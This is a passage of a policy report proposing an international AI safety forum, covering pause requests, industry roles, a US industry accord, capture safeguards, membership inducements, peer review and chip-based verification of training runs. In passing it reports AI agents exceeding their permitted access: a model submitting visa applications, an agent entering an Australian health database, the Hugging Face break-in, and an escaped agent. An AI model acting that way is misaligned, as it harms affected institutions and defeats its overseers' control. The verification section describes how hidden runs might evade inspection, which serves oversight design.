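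The case could still stall if the co-chairs disagreed. Neither would come from a country with a frontier developer, but either might depend on such a country for aid or protection. If they had not agreed after 24 hours, the eight-member executive committee could decide within another 12 hours. Approving a pause would take five votes, including two from each side, so neither the United States nor China could block it alone.

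The developer's government could also refuse. The forum can only make a request, and the charter would commit the government to act within 24 hours or publish its reasons for not acting. Governments can act fast enough when they want to. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of America's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. These were apparently the Anthropic models that foreign users lost before the G7 summit.

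A complete shutdown can also do harm, for example if a hospital relies on the model. Rasser wanted an option between shutdown and inaction, as his title suggests. Chatham House distinguishes circuit breakers, which respond to particular dangerous outputs, from kill switches, which stop or pause the whole system. A pause request should therefore name the narrowest function whose suspension would remove the danger. In the water case, this might be long autonomous tasks, and customers could still ask the model questions. No request would help if the attackers had downloaded an open-weight model, so the cell would have to concentrate on warning other water companies.

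The charter should require the co-chairs to publish their evidence within 30 days of every pause, except for details that would help an attacker. It should also forbid pauses over political content, so that no government could call criticism an emergency.

### What role companies should have

In the water case, the cell could connect the attack to a model only because the developer searched its own logs. Chatham House notes that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, outside evaluators get access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. People with the skills to test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector.

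The forum could give developers observer seats on the council, which would let them speak but not vote. Ministers would get quick answers to technical questions, but they would negotiate limits in front of the companies those limits affect. Observers would also learn about planned thresholds before their smaller competitors did.

A separate industry panel would keep companies further from the decision. It would send written advice to the working groups, which would publish it with their replies. Start-ups and publishers of open-weight models could join, along with banks and hospitals that use AI. The groups would need to set a deadline for this advice, perhaps 21 days, so that the panel could not delay a test by asking for more time. Large companies would still have an advantage, because they can assign full-time staff to write submissions.

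Alternatively, the forum could deal only with governments, which would impose duties on their own companies. Only this arrangement makes the duties enforceable, because a national regulator can fine a developer and the forum can't. But it depends on a willing government. It is also slow, since on day 11 the cell would have had to request the developer's logs through a ministry.

The forum should impose compulsory duties on companies through governments and take advice from an industry panel. The council can invite a company to answer questions about one item and then continue without it, so it doesn't need permanent company observers. During an incident, the incident cell should contact the developer directly and inform the government at the same time.

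### The Super Intelligence Force and its accord

The United States currently relies on companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

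- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

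In early October, the White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

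*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. But the Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and hacks.

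The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies accepted the dates listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December they are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting. The controls should prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That kind of failure led to the Hugging Face break-in.

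The accord has moved quickly, with its first deadlines about three months after the signing, and it covers several developers that the forum might struggle to reach. It also applies during training, before a model's release. But each company hires its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Since the standards are internal to each company, two companies could pass their audits with very different safeguards. The accord also gives other countries no say, even though their citizens use the models and may be harmed by an escaped agent.

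The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) expects Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA has thousands of members and an independent board with directors who represent the public, while an AI body would start with only six companies. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that anyone would trust those six to define safety and judge their own results. It wants government laboratories, public-interest groups and companies that use AI to join, and it wants a forum where allied bodies such as UK AISI can comment.

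The international forum could build on these arrangements without asking Washington to accept foreign control. If the American auditors used the cyber group's tests and an institute in another country repeated part of the work, other members could accept the results. Michael's reporting system could also forward reports of serious incidents to the incident cell. The council should still set the thresholds, because otherwise the accord's signatories would be setting limits for themselves and for competitors in other countries.

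### The lawsuit over a coordinated slowdown

Companies that agree on limits among themselves may also face antitrust claims. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they allege that the companies publicly agreed to slow AI development together.

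The four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that a coordinated slowdown gives customers less for their money than competition would. They say the coordination began before September, and cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That statement could also help the defence, because it explains why a company might be unable to act safely without its rivals. But the statement called for government support for a global effort, not a private agreement.

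According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. By their reasoning, an agreement between competitors could be unlawful even if it set the same limit as a lawful government rule. In his essay, Amodei had anticipated this problem and suggested that the US government mediate the companies' discussions or at least enable them.

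The industry panel should therefore meet with an official present and not discuss the pace of development. OpenAI's proposed common limits on perplexity would be especially risky if developers agreed on them privately instead of leaving them to the council. A pause request would go to one developer through its government, so rivals would not need to consult one another.

### Protection against capture

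A regulator is captured when it starts to serve the industry it oversees. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations compared companies that pay for their own evaluations to the issuers that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities. That model lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but some worry that the public governors' own interests can shift over time.

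The Council on Foreign Relations recommends funding safety specifications only with money from outside the industry and using companies' money for shared testing tools. The forum could split its budget the same way. Members' contributions would pay the experts who write tests and thresholds, and developers' testing fees would pay only for computers and cyber ranges.

Experts on the working groups already have to publish their funding and shareholdings, and they should update these declarations every year. They should also sell any shares in developers before they vote, because disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. The forum could limit former employees of frontier developers to four of a group's twelve votes. An expert who had left a developer within the past year could give advice but not vote.

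Moves from the forum to a company need a cooling-off period too. A tester who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to fail its model. The forum could bar senior staff and voting experts, for a year after they leave, from working for any developer they had assessed. This would make recruitment harder, since developers are the main employers in the field. Paying departing staff half their salary during that year would help. At the Financial Stability Board's average cost per employee, three departures a year would cost about 540,000 Swiss francs. The rule would be hard to enforce once someone had left, so the forum should pay monthly and stop if the person takes a forbidden job.

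### Independent scientists and the public

Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argue in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that scientists and diplomats are working separately. They want a formal channel from the UN's scientific panel into the Global Dialogue's negotiations. The forum could ask the panel whether a proposed test measures the intended harm, and the panel could answer without recommending a threshold.

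Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also propose a trust fund, like the one for the UN's climate science panel, to pay for governments, researchers and civil society groups that cannot otherwise afford to take part. The forum's draft budget covers travel only for delegates from poorer countries. Another 100 trips for independent researchers and civil society groups would cost 500,000 francs. Travel money alone would not give them influence, so any organisation should be able to submit evidence against a test and get a written answer from the working group within 60 days.

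In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would be well suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, which depends on values as well as expertise. It would be too slow for emergencies, and its members could not see the restricted test tasks. The forum could convene one every two years to recommend an acceptable level of risk for each kind of harm, and the council would have to explain publicly any threshold that allowed more risk.

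## Bringing in states and checking compliance

Only governments that belong to the forum have to defend a lax threshold in public. In late 2026 the country with the most frontier developers opposed any new global body, while Britain and China each wanted to lead one. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate, compared with five statements four years earlier.

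### What the main players want

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the American position at the Security Council in September, saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). In June, IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported a similar speech by Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, who wanted governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". Helberg was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 other countries signed the summit's joint statement on AI.

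Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's president, Xi Jinping. Yet the two governments have begun to cooperate. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They would also share testing methods at a dialogue in Shenzhen in November (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After that meeting, Bessent said the two presidents wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

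Running an alert channel is part of the incident cell's job, and sharing test methods is part of a working group's job. The United States therefore seems to object mainly to the council, which could vote on rules for American companies.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should be free to choose their own AI technology. Fu warned against blocs that force others to take sides, and recommended open-source models instead. The forum would give China a say over tests that American and British institutes now write largely without it. But a threshold could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, and open models are the main thing China offers other countries.

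At the UN Dialogue in July, the European Union asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. It has since postponed its own rules on high-risk systems, so it has a strong interest in getting competitors to accept similar duties.

India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and one theme was wider access to computing power and data. The Indian government subsidises computing for start-ups and researchers, and it said in its November 2025 guidelines that it saw no need for a separate AI law. It would probably welcome better AI tests in Hindi and Telugu more than a duty to legislate.

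Smaller states also have reasons to join besides access. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) argue in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that governments without their own experts cannot negotiate confidently with model providers and may leave their laws to consultants or companies. Many of these states avoid choosing a camp. El Salvador, for example, joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the UN Dialogue.

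Britain has the most developed plan. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
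- AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December. Such standards could specify what evidence a developer must show, but they could not certify that a model is safe. UK AISI thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

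The first three guardrails resemble the work of the forum's tiers, but the compact has no thresholds, voting rule or staff yet. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could weaken the text or block it. If that happened, Britain could open the compact to any state willing to sign. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so other countries may find this claim easier to accept if a second institute checks UK AISI's results.

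| Member | What it would gain | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Warnings from abroad, evidence about Chinese models, one set of tests for its companies | Sole control of the tests, and the option of rejecting a threshold without explanation |
| China | A vote on tests, warnings about American agents | Freedom to publish weights without outside testing |
| European Union | Duties like its own for foreign competitors | Some freedom to change its rules alone |
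| India | A vote, and tests in its languages | Some regulatory freedom if its developers reach the frontier |
| Smaller Southern states | Warnings, training and second tests | Scarce staff time, and freedom to have no reporting law |
| United Kingdom | A larger role for its safety institute | Control over methods that other members could amend |

### Who should join first

A forum open to every state from the first day would have the most legitimacy, and any state can be the victim of an AI incident. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, suggests that such a body could avoid deadlock by aiming only to prevent global catastrophes and leaving out human rights and other values that governments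 disagree on. States could add optional agreements on other subjects later.

Even that narrow aim requires governments to make disputed choices about how much risk to accept and which companies to restrain. The UN Dialogue is already open to everyone and has so far produced a summary. Universal membership makes more sense for warnings, which require little agreement, than for votes on thresholds.

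The second option is to start with the frontier states. In September, OpenAI called for an American-led coalition on standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). A group that also included China would cover most of the world's training capacity. According to the UN panel's report, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. The two governments could also agree on a rule much faster than a council of 24.

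However, cooperation between the United States and China depends on the rest of their relationship. At the September summit that produced the incident channel, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months, according to Wu. If trade talks collapsed, the channel might close too. The channel also doesn't require either government to warn anyone else.

Middle powers could begin without permission from the United States or China, as Chesterman and Hall propose. If the EU took part, the coalition would start with some legal reach over American developers, which partly answers the usual objection that middle powers have no authority inside American or Chinese laboratories. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to EU authorities, although it did not have to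 report it in California. The EU would need confidentiality agreements before it could share such reports with the other members.

The coalition is the best way to start, provided the United States and China can join one tier at a time. Sixteen founders, eight Northern and eight Southern, could sign the charter and leave eight of the council's 24 seats open, including a Northern seat for the United States and a Southern seat for China. Until it took its seat, either country could send testers to the working groups and exchange warnings with the incident cell without accepting the council's votes.

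Critics could fairly call this free-riding, since American experts would help write tests whose thresholds their own government ignored. But the cell would be far more useful with American and Chinese reports than without them, and working together on tests might make the council look less threatening. The founders could limit this technical membership to three years, after which a country would have to join fully or lose its place in the working groups. The country should keep its link to the cell either way.

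### What members would get in return

The forum could offer four inducements: access to models, testing help, computing power and early warnings. Early warnings are the least expensive but a poor reward for good behaviour. If the cell withheld a warning from a country outside the forum, patients or bank customers there would suffer, and an agent could use the infected computers to attack members. The cell would therefore warn victims everywhere, and members would also get a guaranteed contact and a say in the procedure.

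Testing help is valuable to a government because a regulator that can test a model in its own languages can dispute a company's claims and write sensible conditions into a contract. Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, and the British budget added £500 million for a package that includes frontier testing and cyber defence. The offer will do little lasting good if British staff run every test. A good measure of the programme would be how many members can repeat a standard cyber test without outside help after two years.

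Many Southern governments most want shared computing power, which is expensive. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, running 1,000 AI chips all year would cost about $22 million, more than half the forum's draft budget, so a separate access programme would have to pay for it. Those 1,000 chips would be enough to adapt and test open models but far too few to train a frontier model.

Altman's inducement was access to models, and its effect depends on which countries could break the rules. Most members have no frontier developer, so they have few thresholds to violate and could lose access mainly for missing a report or failing to pass a law. The United States and China, whose developers could do the most damage, have their own models and would lose little without access. Conditional access might influence countries such as France or South Korea, which have capable developers but also rely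 on American models.

Open models weaken the inducement further. They were roughly seven months behind closed models on a recent cyber range, so a country that lost access could usually switch to an open model that was only slightly behind. Access to the strongest defensive tools is the exception, because a seven-month delay matters a lot to someone trying to fix a flaw before attackers find it.

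### Whether conditional access creates dependence

Suppose a health ministry in a poorer country builds a service on a closed American model to help nurses decide which patients need a doctor. Its government then misses two deadlines for reporting incidents. If the forum cut off access, patients would suffer for an official's mistake. The ministry would also have reason to fear relying on its supplier, as foreign users of Mythos and Fable did in June when a decision in Washington ended their access.

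The same access could help the country if its own staff learned to test the model, the ministry could switch to another supplier, and the government had a vote on the conditions. Bąk and colleagues treat this kind of capacity as a matter of sovereignty. Without it, a member would accept rules in exchange for a service that a foreign company or government could withdraw.

The charter should therefore make access conditional only for capabilities that cross a threshold, such as a model's full hacking ability. Ordinary use for medicine, teaching or administration would continue even if the government was in breach. Any suspension would need a council vote and 12 months' notice, except after a level 4 or 5 incident. The access programme would pay to keep a tested open model ready as a replacement. None of these rules would bind the United States, which could still block exports under its own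 law, so the replacement model is the most important protection.

Bayer would instead apply conditions to the use of models through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to a model. Many customers use advanced models this way. API providers would sign contracts with the international organisation, and users who broke its safety rules could lose their access keys. This is fairer than punishing a country because it affects the company or person responsible. But it would not affect anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model, and Bayer acknowledges that an AI system without a connection could still act through people.

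### Peer review without inspectors

The Financial Stability Board reviews its members using teams of officials from other members. A team sends questions to the government under review, drafts a report and discusses it with the other members, and the board then publishes it. The board reviewed the United States in 2013 and China in 2015. The Chinese review covered lending outside the regular banking system, a sensitive subject at the time. Both governments have therefore accepted published criticism from foreign officials in a body that cannot punish them.

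The effects of peer review are harder to establish, since a government may have already favoured the recommendations it adopts. Reviews by the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules for banks, offer a clearer test because the committee grades each member's rules. Several countries amended their rules during the review, presumably to get a better grade. But in December 2014 the committee rated the EU "materially non-compliant", and the EU has kept an exemption the reviewers criticised, which covers some derivatives. Peer review seems to work well unless the government or an important industry strongly objects to the rule.

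The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, adds pressure. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations, although these have no legal force. In a mutual evaluation, assessors from other countries visit for about two weeks and grade the country's laws and how well they work. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and monitors their progress. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks its members to take countermeasures against some of them.

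Countries change their laws when the FATF lists them. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were faster to criminalize terrorist financing, and attributed much of this to banks and investors who treat listed countries as risky. By the FATF's own count in 2022, the share of countries with satisfactory laws and rules had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%, though many still struggled to apply them effectively.

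The same market reaction makes listing costly. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. For a $50 billion economy, that would be $3.8 billion. The estimate is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that also deter investors. But even a third of that loss would be serious for a poor country that lacked the trained staff to meet the standard.

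Poorer states are also more likely to be listed. After the October 2025 update, the grey list had 20 jurisdictions. Eight were in Africa, and none belonged to the G7. In 2016, assessors gave the United States the lowest possible grade for transparency about who owns companies, but its better results in other areas kept it off the list. The FATF's roughly 40 members decide who is listed, while most listed countries belong only to its regional partner bodies. The FATF changed its criteria in October 2024 to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and it now seldom puts the least developed countries under this review unless they pose a significant risk.

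### A review system for the forum

The forum could review members that have a frontier developer every two years and the rest every five. If five of 40 members had one, that would mean nine or ten reviews a year. If each review took four people six weeks, the reviews would need five or six full-time staff, many of whom members could lend. At least one reviewer should come from each constituency, and none from a country whose companies compete directly with those under review.

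Reviewers would begin with facts that they can count, such as how often the national contact point answers test calls and how many released models have a published verdict. They would also look for unreported incidents by comparing two sources. If companies reported *n*<sub>1</sub> incidents, employees, victims and researchers reported *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* incidents appeared in both groups, the estimated total is

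$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose companies in one country reported 40 incidents to the cell and outsiders reported 20, with ten in both groups. The estimated total is 80. By that estimate, companies reported about half of all incidents, and about 30 were reported by neither group. This method assumes that the two groups find incidents independently. In practice, both are likely to report the most visible incidents, which makes the estimate too low. The reviewers should treat the estimate as a reason to ask questions.

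The final report should distinguish members that lack the means to comply from members that refuse. Those that lack the means would get help and a new deadline, and would not be publicly listed. The council could list a member that refuses only if it had a frontier developer and had still not acted a year after a warning. Listing would require a two-thirds majority on each side, so neither the United States nor China could block its own listing alone.

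Banks do not currently punish countries for poor AI rules, so listing a country would need to have some other consequence. Members could agree that their public bodies would not buy new models from a listed country until a safety institute in another country had tested them. A large developer in a listed country would then lose some government contracts, which would give it a reason to lobby its own government to comply. The agreement would have little effect on a developer whose customers were mostly private companies.

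Bąk and colleagues suggest the UN's Universal Periodic Review as a model for following up on promises. Each UN member in turn receives human rights recommendations from the others. The review is less selective than the FATF's system, but it too relies on attendance, and the United States did not attend its own review in November 2025. The forum's reviewers should be able to finish a report from public evidence when a government does not cooperate.

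### What technical verification could add

Reviewers can compare a law with the charter, but they cannot discover a model that a company has kept secret. Researchers have proposed checking the computer chips. In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could regularly store a short fingerprint of the model weights held in their memory, while the developer kept a record of each training run. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, compare their fingerprints with the record and repeat small parts of the training to check that the record was accurate.

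Random checks can be efficient. If a developer used a fraction *f* of its chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors examined *n* chips, the chance of finding at least one of them would be

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

If the run used 5% of the chips, checking 90 would give a 99% chance of detection, no matter how many thousands the developer owned. But this works only if the inspectors choose from a complete list, and a developer that wanted to cheat would leave some chips off it.

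Hiding a very large run would still be difficult. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, assuming each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only a tenth as many chips and could fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre. A system that reliably found only the largest runs would therefore miss dangerous models trained with less computing power.

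Several other parts remain unproven. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheat could try to hide within that tolerance. Reinforcement learning consists largely of a model generating text, so it looks much like serving customers. Nobody has shown that a chip's security features would withstand a government that had the chip in its own laboratory. Developers would also need proof that inspectors could not copy their weights or training methods.

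*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, therefore recommends six overlapping methods, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor the chips from outside, and whistleblower programmes. The hardware needs years of development and hostile testing, but whistleblowing needs no new technology, and the cell would already accept reports from employees.

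The forum could run a trial before relying on any of this technology. A member would lend a cluster of 1,000 chips, one team would try to conceal a training run on it, and a team of inspectors would try to find the run without seeing confidential data. The council should not adopt a training limit that depends on the technology until inspectors have repeatedly found runs hidden by teams from several countries. Tests of finished models and incident reporting can go ahead in the meantime.

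### The first year

A second UN Dialogue is scheduled for May 2027, and Britain holds the G20 presidency that year. The founders could use both without waiting for either to approve the forum. The numbers below are illustrative, but the founders should publish their own in January so that nobody can redefine success later.

| Period in 2027 | Step | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
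| January–March | Sixteen states sign the charter and name contact points | At least 14 contact points answer an unannounced call within an hour | Fewer than 12 signatures, or fewer than five from either side |
| April | The incident cell opens with borrowed staff | By the end of June, at least three reports arrive before the press covers the events | The cell learns of every event from the news |
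| May | The co-chairs invite all states at the UN Dialogue to register for warnings | 40 non-members register by the end of July | Fewer than ten register |
| June–August | Three institutes, one of them in a Southern state, run the same cyber test | All three reach the same verdict on the model | The verdicts differ, and a repeat does not explain why |
| September | The cyber group issues its first provisional threshold | Eleven founders have put it into national rules by mid-December | Fewer than six have done so |
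| October–November | Britain and one Southern founder undergo trial reviews | Both reports appear in full within 30 days | Either government delays or edits its report |
| December | The council decides the second year's budget | The United States or China has joined a test or sent a warning | Neither has taken part in any tier |

The signs of failure call for different responses. If no early reports have reached the cell by the end of June, the founders should first review their own reporting laws and the protection they offer employees, because hiring more duty officers would not help. If the three institutes disagree about a model, the cyber group should postpone the September threshold until it knows why.

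If neither the United States nor China has taken part by December, the forum should spend its second-year budget on issuing warnings, helping with testing and using the EU's legal authority over foreign developers. The working groups could keep their thresholds for models sold in member countries, but the council should stop presenting them as limits on frontier models until at least one of the two governments agrees to apply them.
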